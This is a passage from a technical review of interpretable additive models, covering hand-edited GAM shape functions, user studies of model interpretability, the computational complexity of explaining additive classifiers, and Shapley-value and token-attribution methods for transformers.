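Software makes it easy for experts to change a curve they object to. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that lets doctors edit a shape function by hand. It recalculates the model's accuracy as they work, shows which kinds of patient the edit affects, and keeps a reversible history in which they can record their reasons. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) explains how the tool makes a section of the curve always rise or always fall. It finds the rising or falling curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values that many patients share.

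In the main example in both papers, a doctor replaces the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia between ages 81 and 87 with a gradual rise. Caruana and colleagues saw a jump at 86, which is within this range. The edit improves the model if the jump is noise, but it hides a problem the hospital ought to know about if doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The doctor should find out which is true before smoothing the curve.

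Deleting a term has less predictable results when other features carry the same signal. Suppose someone deletes the x2 term in the example of x1 and its near-copy x2. The model with slopes 1 and 0 is unaffected. The one with slopes 0.5 and 0.5 now predicts half of what it should, and the one with slopes 5 and −4 predicts five times what it should. Centring keeps the average prediction right in all three cases, but individual predictions can still be wrong.

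If the purpose is to remove an unwanted pattern, part of it may also survive. Suppose the data make asthma look protective and the fitted model divides the effect between two correlated features, with a slope of −0.4 for asthma and −0.2 for wheezing. Deleting the asthma term leaves wheezing at −0.2, so the model still underestimates the risk of many asthma patients. Dropping the asthma column and retraining makes things worse. In an ordinary linear regression with both features scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the slope for wheezing becomes

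−0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.52

The wheezing term now produces most of the pattern, and readers can no longer spot the problem in an asthma term. The same thing happened with the simulated salaries, where retraining without sex left the gap between men and women unchanged. When a pattern is unwanted, it is therefore better to keep the column during training and edit its term afterwards. The editor should then compare the scores of patients with and without asthma who are otherwise similar in important respects. If the asthma patients still score lower, other terms are producing the rest of the pattern.

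Zhong and colleagues point out that a model may no longer perform well after direct editing. Their method instead searches a set of models that perform well for the one closest to the curve the user asks for. In the diabetes model, the risk curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. They imagined two users who asked to remove the jump in different ways. Both requests fell outside the set, and in each case the closest model in the set kept a small step. The calculation took about two thousandths of a second, so a user could try many versions.

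This safeguard is sensible when the data are sound and the user might be mistaken, but it would be wrong for asthma. A model counts as good here if it fits the recorded deaths, which reflect the intensive care. If a doctor's correction moved the model outside the set, the program would pull it back towards the pattern the doctor was trying to remove. The accuracy display in GAM Changer has the same weakness if the hospital tests the edit on its old records.

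### Whether the faults are visible

Defenders of additive models can reply that unrestricted models have all these faults too, and that an additive model at least lets people see them. Caruana and colleagues similarly assume that accurate models such as boosted trees contain jumps like the ones in their age curve, but that nobody notices or investigates them because the models are harder to read.

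The reply is right about asthma, because the faulty term was a single plot with a familiar label and it contradicted what every doctor knows. But readers notice such a fault because it looks wrong, and many faults look plausible. If x1 and its near-copy each have a slope of 0.5, the plots show two gentle lines that nobody would question. EBM-BF's flat curve for race looks more reassuring than the spline model's steep one but is no more trustworthy. The vaccination term of +0.15 looks odd only because people already know that vaccines work, and the same term for a new drug might be accepted as a finding.

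Siems and colleagues note that concurvity is often easy to see in forecasts of a single time series, where every component is a function of time. When they gave a forecasting model 400 waves each for its daily and weekly cycles, the two curves developed rapid wiggles that visibly cancelled each other out. In tabular data, each feature's curve has its own horizontal axis, so a reader cannot lay one curve over another and may miss the problem unless someone measures it.

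These checks are easier to run on an additive model than on an unrestricted one. Each prediction is already split into one contribution per feature, so an analyst can compute the correlations between contributions without running the model again. Comparing two fits means comparing ten pairs of curves, whereas two unrestricted models can differ in ways that one-variable plots would not reveal. A hospital that receives only the finished plots cannot run the checks, because it also needs the patients' records to compute the correlations and the training data to refit the model.

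## What people and algorithms can work out from an additive model

Researchers can measure how well people who have only the plots of an additive model predict its output for a new case, or notice when a prediction is badly wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that users' behaviour, rather than modellers' intuitions, should determine what counts as interpretable. Researchers can test algorithms in the same way, by measuring how long a computer needs to answer a stated question about a model, such as which facts were enough to cause a refusal.

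### Guessing apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated apartment sale prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for nearly every apartment, the same prediction, so the groups differed essentially in how the experimenters presented the model.

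In the first two experiments, participants began by guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) guessed best. Those who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. A linear model with eight features is small by the standards of the field, but few people can add up eight products in their heads.

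Participants then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in their model. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than its users, so they would have made better estimates by following it.

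Seeing the weights made people do worse on apartments that the model overpriced. One of these had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The last column below compares people who saw the weights with people who did not.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Correction of the error by people who saw the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
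| 1 | 1,250 | Original version | Smaller |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Smaller |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's output | Smaller |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who are busy with the weights overlook what is unusual about the apartment. They also considered that participants in the first two experiments set their own price while looking at their guess of the model's output, and that those who knew the weights had guessed a higher and more accurate figure. The effect remained when the fourth experiment removed this step, so the step can't be the whole explanation.

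The overpricing occurs because the model is additive. The researchers trace it to the fact that the model leaves out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, which is an interaction. Even the eight-feature model, which used both numbers, made the error. People who use an additive model have to account for missing interactions themselves, and seeing the weights made them less likely to do so. However, the researchers had used the same weights to find the problem. They chose apartments with too many bathrooms because they could see that the weight on bathrooms was large. Readable terms may well help someone looking for failures but distract someone pricing an apartment.

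These experiments do not test additivity, because every model in them was linear. They also involved only lay people and a single task. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to compensate for its correlation with the number of bedrooms, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge may have confused people.

### Log-odds, probabilities and a clipped line

Dervovic and colleagues tested people with more training by sending a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JP Morgan. They analysed the answers of 36. Each question showed a logistic regression with two features beside its linearised version, which uses a straight line clipped at 0 and 1 instead of the S-shaped curve. Participants saw the coefficients, an input, both outputs, and a change to one feature. They had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and whether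 it would move by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Nobody told them what kinds of model these were.

With the linearised model, the prediction changes by the coefficient times the change in the feature. With the logistic model, the size of the change also depends on the starting risk, as it did for Alice and Bob. Participants did better with the linearised models, by 23 to 50 percentage points when judging the size of the change and by 3 to 16 when judging its direction (95 per cent confidence intervals). Their most common answer about the size of a change in a logistic model was "don't know".

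The advantage on direction is odd, since the sign of the coefficient gives the right answer for both models. Some participants presumably never worked out a rule. The gap on size may also partly reflect that participants didn't guess one model was logistic, and practitioners who know the formula and have a calculator might do much better. Still, the participants were people who work with models professionally. Dervovic and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues as earlier evidence that experts misinterpret explanations too.

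Both models are additive on some scale, so the study mainly tests the choice of scale. It also comes close to testing additivity, because the questions were about probabilities and only the linearised model is additive on that scale. But linearising also turns a curve into a straight line, and the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The clipping also discards information. It turns every risk below about 7 per cent into 0 and every risk above about 93 per cent into 1, so a lender can't tell a risk of 6 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. On data from the online lender Lending Club, about 80 per cent of the predictions of two linearised models were 0 or 1.

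### Curves with many turns

With curved terms, the shape of a plot also affects how hard it is to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, compared visual properties of 144 shape plots with the mental effort 57 participants reported. They built a simple model that predicts this effort from the number of kinks (local peaks and troughs). A modeller could use it to flag demanding plots before showing them to anyone.

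The result gives some support to the complaint that the curves of explainable boosting machines are too jagged. But how much effort a model seems to take is a poor measure of how well people can use it. In the survey by Dervovic and colleagues, people did much better with the linearised models, but when asked which kind was easier to use, 13 chose the linearised models, one chose the logistic ones, and more than 13 chose neither. A kink can also be the most informative part of a plot, as with the drop at the filled-in oxygen value in the intensive care data.

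Kruschel and colleagues varied the shape of the terms, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number and visibility of the weights, and Dervovic and colleagues varied the link function. None of them compared an additive model with an otherwise similar model that has an interaction. According to Dervovic and colleagues, a 2020 study by Abdul and colleagues measured people's mental effort with sparse linear models and GAMs, but it didn't make this comparison either. Researchers could test the effect of an interaction directly by giving one group Table A and another group Table B, the two bank scores that differ in a single cell, and asking both groups to predict scores, judge the effect of a higher income and spot a planted error. Repeating the test with more features would show how quickly any advantage of additivity grows.

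### Facts that settle a decision

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how quickly the computation needed to explain an additive model grows with the model's size. Its classifiers output "yes" when the sum of the terms reaches a threshold. The refused applicant from the earlier scorecard can serve as an example, with a pass mark of 100 and an invented maximum for each factor.

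| Factor | Applicant | Maximum | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Debt ratio | 20 | 44 | 24 |
| Age of accounts | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 75 | 150 | 75 |

A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Here, payment history and debt ratio are a sufficient reason for refusal, because the best possible total with both fixed is 30 + 20 + 30 + 16 = 96. No single feature is sufficient, since even with payment history fixed the total could reach 120.

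A *minimal change* is a smallest set of features whose values, if changed, could reverse the decision. Changing payment history alone would be enough here, because a perfect record would bring the total to 105. A feature is *redundant* if changing it would not reverse the decision for any possible applicant.

To find a smallest sufficient reason, a computer ranks the features by gain, meaning how far changing each one could move the total toward the opposite decision. It then fixes features in order, starting with the largest gain, until the remaining gains can't reverse the decision. To find a minimal change, it changes features in the same order until the decision reverses. This works because the gains add up, so no pair of features has a larger combined gain than the top two. For fifty features, the computer only has to calculate fifty gains and sort them. In a model with interactions,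 the gain from changing two features can differ from the sum of their separate gains, so the ranking may be wrong.

Bassan and colleagues leave interactions to future work, but pairwise terms are enough to make this task hard. Suppose all features are yes-or-no and certain pairs add a point when their two features differ. Finding the highest possible total then means dividing the features into two groups so that as many of these pairs as possible are split. This is the maximum cut problem. It is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. With ten pairs a computer can try every possibility, but with hundreds of interlocking pairs it may not finish. A strictly additive model therefore has an advantage here over a GAM with many pairwise terms.

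These guarantees cover every combination of values, including ones that no applicant has. A smaller set than the one the algorithm finds may therefore be enough to determine the decision for all realistic applicants.

### Counting and the knapsack problem

A lender might instead ask what proportion of all combinations of the other factors would still lead to refusal if this applicant's payment history stayed fixed. The highest and lowest possible totals no longer provide the answer, because it depends on how many combinations fall on each side of the pass mark.

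An additive model might score applicants on four yes-or-no items worth 3, 5, 6 and 9 points, with a pass mark of 12. Counting the combinations of answers that fail, with at most 11 points, is the same as counting the ways to load a knapsack that holds 11 kilograms from four objects weighing 3, 5, 6 and 9 kilograms. Of the 16 combinations, 8 fail, including the one with no points (the empty knapsack). With 50 items there are more than a quadrillion combinations.

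Counting exactly how many sets of items fit in a knapsack is *#P-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check. A scorecard can represent any such knapsack, so there is no fast general method for counting exactly the inputs that an additive classifier assigns to a class, unless all these counting problems have fast methods too.

Small whole-number points allow a shortcut. Keep a tally of how many selections produce each total, and add the items one at a time. For an item worth w points,

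new count at total t = old count at t + old count at t − w

With 50 items worth up to 20 points each, there are at most 1,001 totals, so about 50,000 additions are enough. Bassan and colleagues prove that a method of this kind works whenever each feature has a few possible values and the model's numbers are small enough. The integer scorecards that RiskSLIM produces are ideal for it. If the points have fifteen decimal places, nearly every selection has its own total, and the tally saves no work. Rounding the points makes the method useful again but changes some decisions near the pass mark.

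It is similarly hard to tell whether an item is redundant, meaning that it never changes a decision. Suppose one item is worth 5 points, all the others are worth multiples of 10, and the pass mark is 100. Without the 5-point item, an applicant has either at most 90 points or at least 100, so the item is redundant, even though its plot shows an effect. To test for redundancy in general, a computer has to check whether any selection of the other items falls short of the pass mark by no more than the item's points (here, a total of at least 95 but less than 100), which is again a knapsack problem.

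With continuous features and continuous curves, there are no such gaps between totals. If the model makes each decision for at least one input, every feature whose curve is not flat can change the decision in some case. The redundant features are therefore the ones with flat curves, which anyone can see in a plot.

Counting can be harder with an additive model than with a single decision tree. Each final score in a tree covers a block of combinations, so one can find the size of each block by multiplying the numbers of values each feature can take within it, then add up the blocks that lead to refusal. The tree version of Table B is not additive, but refusals in such a tree remain easy to count even with thousands of branches.

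### Shapley values of a score and of a decision

A Shapley value is a feature's share of one prediction, averaged over all orders in which the features could be revealed. For an additive score with independent features, the order makes no difference. Before income is known, the expected score contains the average of the income term, and afterwards it contains the term's actual value. The change is the same whatever else is known, so the Shapley value of feature j is

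fj(xj) − average of fj

In Table A, with half the customers high on each feature, high income gets 20 − 10 = 10 points and high debt gets 10 − 5 = 5. These are the heights of the centred terms, so someone who has the plots already has the Shapley values. (The formula that Bassan and colleagues derive also divides by the number of features. That is a slip, because the weights in the average sum to 1, but it has no bearing on computing time.)

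Now suppose the bank makes its offer only to customers who score at least 40, which requires both high income and high debt. The chance of an offer is 1/4 when we know nothing about the customer, 1/2 when we know that one of the two features is high, and 1 when we know that both are.

| Order of revealing | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Debt, then income | 1/2 | 1/4 |
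| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Income contributes twice as many points as debt to the score, but the two contribute equally to the decision because neither reaches the threshold without the other. The threshold therefore creates an interaction between them. With many features, the chance of a "yes" depends on how many combinations of the unknown features reach the threshold, so the computer has to solve the counting problem again. A lender can avoid this by explaining the score instead of the decision, but the two explanations can differ considerably, as in this example.

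### One feature can contain a whole formula

The table below summarizes the results of Bassan and colleagues. "Easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means that no method can achieve this, assuming the standard conjectures of complexity theory are true.

| Question | A few values per feature, any curves | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, neural networks or boosted trees |
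|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the minimal change? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Is this feature redundant? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| What proportion of combinations keeps the decision? | Hard, except with small whole numbers | Hard | Hard |
| What are the Shapley values of the decision? | Hard, except with small whole numbers | Hard | Hard |
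| What are the Shapley values of the score? | Easy | Easy | Hard |

For features with a very large range of whole numbers, the results are the same as for continuous features, except that redundancy is hard for splines too.

The easy methods need the highest, lowest or average value of each term, and the type of curve affects how hard these are to find. If a feature has only a few possible values, the computer can try them all. For a cubic spline, checking the ends and turning points of each polynomial piece is enough to find the highest and lowest values. The terms of a neural additive model are harder, because even a deep network with a single input can produce an extremely complicated curve.

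The hardness proof for these networks packs a whole logical formula into one feature. A whole number between 0 and 2^n − 1 has n binary digits, which can stand for n yes-or-no variables. A network can extract the digits one by one. For numbers from 0 to 7, for example,

max(0, x − 3) − max(0, x − 4)

is 1 if x is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, which is the first binary digit. Later layers extract the remaining digits and evaluate the formula. To find the highest point of the curve, one then has to find out whether any combination of digits makes the formula true, a standard NP-hard problem. The model has one feature and is trivially additive, but additivity doesn't help, because all the difficulty is inside a single term.

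However, the claim that most of these questions are hard for explainable boosting machines seems to be mistaken. Their curves are step functions, and each has at most one more step than its trees have split points, so a computer can evaluate every step. Bassan and colleagues' proof treats a binary digit of x as 1 whenever x is at least the corresponding power of two. But 4, which is 100 in binary, is at least 1, 2 and 4, although only one of its digits is 1. These models therefore belong with splines in the table, except on redundancy, because the jumps in their curves can leave the same gaps between totals as a scorecard does.

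Bassan and colleagues also compare additive models with unrestricted networks and tree ensembles. When each feature has a few values, additive form makes four hard tasks easy: checking a sufficient reason, finding the smallest one, finding a minimal change, and computing Shapley values for a score. With continuous features and a network for each term, only finding the smallest sufficient reason moves to a lower complexity class, and it remains hard. If boosting machines are classed with splines, making boosted trees additive has a larger benefit than the paper claims.

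### Whether hardness matters for small models

These proofs concern the worst case as models grow without limit. Exact counting is feasible for small models, and defenders of additive models can reply that a readable model is small. Ten features with ten values each have 10 billion combinations, but a computer can count those below the threshold without checking each one. It splits the features into two groups of five, computes the 100,000 possible subtotals of each group and sorts one of the lists. For each subtotal in the other list, it then looks up how many subtotals in the sorted list keep the sum below the threshold. This takes a few million steps and no rounding, and it works because the model is additive. With fifty such features, each group would have 10^25 subtotals, too many to compute.

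An exact count is also rarely necessary. If a computer draws 10,000 combinations at random, the proportion that leads to refusal will usually be within one percentage point of the true figure. Sampling works less well for rare outcomes, since a sample of that size will probably miss a decision that occurs in one combination in a million.

The hard networks are also unlike the models that people read. A curve that encodes a formula with 50 variables can rise and fall so many times that no one could read its plot. Real features also tend to have limited precision. Age in whole years has about a hundred values, and income in whole dollars below a million has a million. A computer can run that many values through one network in seconds. Bassan and colleagues recommend rounding the coefficients and dividing features into intervals, which is already common in fitting GAMs.

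Computational hardness is more likely to matter for additive models with hundreds or thousands of curves, such as the neural additive models in the accuracy comparisons, which have up to 5,000. Exact counting may be infeasible for these models unless the terms are small whole numbers. But if each feature has a few values, a computer can still find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by sorting 5,000 gains, although that reason may contain too many features to read comfortably.

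## Summarising a non-additive model by a sum

A sum can also be used to explain a model that is not additive. Suppose a bank's scores follow Table B, which includes an interaction. The bank can still tell a customer with high income and high debt that the average score is 30, that high income added 17.5 points and high debt 12.5, and that the total is 60. This explanation has the same form as one from an additive model, but the number of points added for high income may be different for the next customer who has it.

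The figures 17.5 and 12.5 are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and Lundberg and Lee brought it into wide use in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

### How the shares are calculated

Let v(S) be the model's average output when we know only the features in the set S. If S is empty, v(S) is the average over all customers, and if S contains every feature, it is the prediction itself. A feature's credit is the change in v when it is revealed, and its Shapley value averages that credit over all orders. For Table B, with half the customers high on each feature and the two features independent, the customer's shares are:

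| Order | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 45 − 30 = 15 | 60 − 45 = 15 |
| Debt, then income | 60 − 40 = 20 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Within each order, every intermediate average is added once and subtracted once, so the credits add up to the prediction minus the average, here 60 − 30. Averaging the credits over the orders leaves this total unchanged. This holds for any model, however strongly its features interact, so shares that add up are no evidence that the model is additive.

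With d features, one can group the orders by which features come before feature i:

φi = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and the weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

### Every interaction is split equally

The functional ANOVA of Table B gives this customer an income term of 15, a debt term of 10 and an interaction of 5. Each Shapley value is the feature's own term plus half the interaction.

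The same rule holds for any number of features. With independent features, an interaction term averages to zero as long as at least one of its features is unknown, so it enters v only when the last of them is revealed, and that feature gets all the credit. Over all orders, each of the k features in a term comes last equally often, so each receives 1/k of it:

φ1 = f1 + ½(f12 + f13 + ...) + ⅓(f123 + f124 + ...) + ...

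Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that the formula above also holds without independence. If a rule for computing v(S) uses only the values of the features in S, and returns the prediction when S contains every feature, then it corresponds to exactly one way of splitting the model into terms, and the formula holds for those terms. Choosing how to treat unknown features is therefore the same as choosing a decomposition.

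The formula also shows how much the shares leave out. An additive score of 0, 35, 25 and 60, in the row order of Table B, gives the same customer the same average and the same shares of 17.5 and 12.5, so nobody could tell from this explanation alone which of the two models the bank uses. To remedy this, Bordt and von Luxburg propose *n-Shapley values*, which list interactions of up to n features separately. These are the ordinary Shapley values when n = 1 and the full decomposition when n = d.

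### Terms that cancel

The model f = x1 − 2·x1·x2, where each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, has an average output of 0. The term for x1 is x1 itself, the term for x2 is zero, and the interaction is −2·x1·x2.

| x1 | x2 | Output | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 | Output if x1 switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1 | −1 |
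| 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 | 3 |

In the first row, x1 has a Shapley value of zero, yet switching it moves the output from −1 to 1. Revealing x1 first raises the expected output by 1 and revealing it last lowers it by 1, so the two contributions cancel. Liu and Hiabu call this Shapley cancellation and conclude that a value of zero does not mean a feature is irrelevant, even for the particular input being explained.

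An analyst with many cases can detect the problem by plotting the Shapley values of x1 against x1. At x1 = 1, the plot shows Shapley values of both 0 and 2, whereas an additive model would give a single value. A customer who receives only their own explanation cannot make this plot.

One could also give that customer a second number, the sum of all interaction terms that contain the feature. Di Cecco proves that this sum equals his four-point residual averaged over random partners for a fixed case. In the first row the sum is −2, so an explanation could list x1 as "share 0, interactions −2". Interactions of +2 and −2 with two other features would cancel in this sum, so the average squared residual is a safer warning.

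Partial dependence plots, which average the output over all cases at each value of one feature, fail on this function in another way. The plot for x1 is a line that rises from −1 to 1, but in the half of cases where x2 = 1, the output falls as x1 rises. The plot for x2 is flat at zero, although switching x2 always changes the output by 4.

Liu and Hiabu prefer products because these plots miss interactions. A partial dependence plot normally recovers the factors of a product. The present example, x1·(1 − 2·x2), is an exception because the plot for x2 multiplies 1 − 2·x2 by the average of x1, which is zero. Liu and Hiabu require positive factors, which prevents this cancellation within a single product, but it can return if the model subtracts one product from another and a single plot combines them.

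### When Shapley values recover an additive model

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the *interventional* Shapley values of an additive score equal the heights of its centred curves, even when the features are correlated. These values are computed by fixing the known features and drawing the others from the whole population, ignoring any correlation between the two sets of features. *Observational* Shapley values average only over people who share the known values, and they are guaranteed to equal the curve heights only if the features are independent.

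Suppose a score ignores debt and is 10 for low income and 30 for high income. Suppose also that 80 per cent of customers with high debt have high income, as in the earlier population with correlated features. For a customer who is high on both, the interventional values are 10 for income and 0 for debt. In the observational version, learning that debt is high raises the expected score from 20 to 26, because high income is now more likely. Debt therefore receives 3 of the 10 points, although the model never uses it. This is a reasonable measure of what debt reveals about the score, but it would be a poor basis for a refusal letter, since the CFPB wants reasons that describe factors the lender actually considered.

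The recovery works well in practice, at least in a simple case. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM on US survey data about travel and applied the standard SHAP software with its default settings. The SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve, which had sharp steps.

They also measure how far a model is from additive by averaging the number of features per term, weighting each term by its size. Ignoring the constant, an additive model scores 1. The function x1 − 2·x1·x2 scores (1·1 + 2·2)/(1 + 2), or about 1.67. Among the classifiers they compared on four datasets, the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past cases, had a very high score but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. They note that showing those cases is enough to explain its predictions. A model can therefore be very far from additive and still be easy to explain, if the explanation doesn't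 have to be a sum.

The terms become difficult to estimate as interactions involve more features. In a simulation with up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could precisely measure an interaction among three features but could only detect an interaction among seven. With too few samples, the estimates contained lower-order effects that did not exist.

### Four explanations of one passenger

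Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict survival on the *Titanic* from age, sex and ticket class. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the forest predicted a 96.4 per cent chance of survival. They explained this prediction with SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to artificial cases near the real one) and Break Down (which introduces the features in one chosen order).

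| Method | Age | Sex | Ticket class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down: sex, class, age | +0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | +0.27 | −0.19 | +0.48 |
| SHAP | +0.41 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| LIME (relative importance) | −0.16 | +0.41 | −0.03 |

Travelling in second class lowers the boy's predicted chance of survival in one order and raises it sharply in the other, and both accounts are correct. Second class slightly lowers the prediction for a male passenger of unknown age, because most second-class passengers were adults, but it greatly raises the prediction for a small boy, because the forest predicts that far fewer boys in third class survive. Sex seems to interact with the other features too. It contributes −0.19 when it comes first, but its SHAP average is −0.09, so it must contribute much less on average in the remaining orders.

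Gosiewska and Biecek suggest drawing an error bar on each contribution to show how much it varies over random orders. For x1 in the first row of the earlier table, the bar would run from −1 to 1 around a value of zero, a clear warning that the contribution depends on the order. An additive model's bars have no width when the averages are interventional. They also propose iBreakDown, which looks for pairs of features with a strong interaction and reports each pair as one item. In the boy's case, age and class together contribute +0.535.

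The error bar is the more modest proposal and probably the more useful one, because it keeps the explanation short and marks the parts that readers should not rely on. However, it describes only the variation between orders, so it would not show that the forest's predictions for second-class boys are wrong.

### Why a transformer does not add up its words

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An additive explanation gives each token a score, which is the predicted drop in the output when that token is removed. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that transformers, the networks behind most current language models, cannot compute a sum of such scores except in trivial cases.

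The proof relies on a transformer's attention mechanism, which combines tokens by taking a weighted average of their vectors, with weights that add up to 1. If the input is the word "perfect" written once, twice or three times, all copies have the same vector, so their average and everything the model computes from it are the same at every length. An additive model in which "perfect" contributes 1.5 would output 1.5, 3 and 4.5, plus a constant. Adding layers to the transformer doesn't help, because all copies leave the first layer with identical vectors, so the same argument applies to the next. The only additive functions a transformer can represent are constants and functions of the first token alone.

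The theorem has assumptions that limit what one can conclude about real models:

- It leaves out position information, which real transformers add to each token and which would let them detect the length of a text. Leemann and colleagues reply that undoing the averaging for every possible text would take an unreasonably large network.
- It covers texts made up entirely of one repeated token. BERT, a widely used model for classifying text, puts a fixed marker at the start of every input. The marker's share of attention can shrink as the text grows, which is another clue to the length.
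- It requires the sum to be right at every length up to the maximum. If all texts have exactly 20 tokens, their sum is 20 times their average, and a later layer can do that multiplication.

The last point matters for explanations because many methods "remove" a word by replacing it with a neutral placeholder. The input then stays the same length, so the theorem does not apply, and the only way to find out how well a sum fits is to measure it.

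Leemann and colleagues also ran experiments on unmodified models. They generated artificial reviews from ten words, labelled them by an additive rule, and trained BERT, the smaller DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them. The transformers' outputs barely changed as "perfect" was repeated, while ordinary fully connected networks followed the rule fairly well. The artificial reviews contained about 15 random words and almost never consisted of one repeated word, so this test partly measures extrapolation. But additive models also failed to match the transformers' outputs on reviews from the artificial dataset itself, which is harder to attribute to extrapolation.

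Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token a value and an importance, and predicts the average of the values weighted by importance. If "excellent" has a value of 3 and a weight of 4, and "the" has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 1, the prediction is (12 + 0.5)/5 = 2.5. On real film reviews with up to ten random tokens removed, SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70 per cent less error than its closest competitor. When the researchers instead deleted tokens in order of importance and tracked how the prediction changed, SLALOM and SHAP tied on average. Additive scores can apparently rank tokens well even when they predict the size of the effects badly.

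### Measuring interactions between words

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what additive scores miss. The sentence is favourable, but removing "never" makes it unfavourable. Additive methods assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, although the effect comes from the two words together.

The relevant combinations are hard to find because a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few combinations matter much. It runs the model on thousands of versions of the text with different words masked. It chooses the masks with an error-correcting code, which lets it identify the important groups from the pattern of changes in the output.

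To compare methods, Kang and colleagues masked each text in 10,000 random ways and tested how well each explanation predicted the model's output. They measured this with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the outputs. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output. They used DistilBERT for the sentiment task and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for the two question-answering tasks, DROP and HotpotQA.

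| Task | Length | SPEX | Banzhaf | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
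| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

A Banzhaf value is a feature's average effect when every combination of the other features is equally likely. The Banzhaf column is the most informative about additivity because these values are the slopes of the best additive fit to random masks. The best sum therefore misses about a third of the variance for reviews of 32 to 63 words and more than 60 per cent for short HotpotQA questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several sentences, so strong interactions are expected. The advantage of SPEX is much smaller on the longest texts.

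SHAP's negative scores look alarming but partly reflect a mismatch between the method and the test. Shapley values have to be exact for the complete text and for the empty one, whereas random masks keep about half the words. The earlier function shows the effect at (1, 1):

| Known inputs | Average output | Shapley sum | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
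| x2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Both additive columns use the same slopes, 0 for x1 and −1 for x2, and differ only in the starting point. The Shapley sum is right in the first and last rows but off by 1 in between, for an R² of 0. The best fit is off by 0.5 in every row, for an R² of 0.5. In a long review, a similar offset can make the prediction wrong in the same way for every half-masked version, which may explain much of the −6.77.

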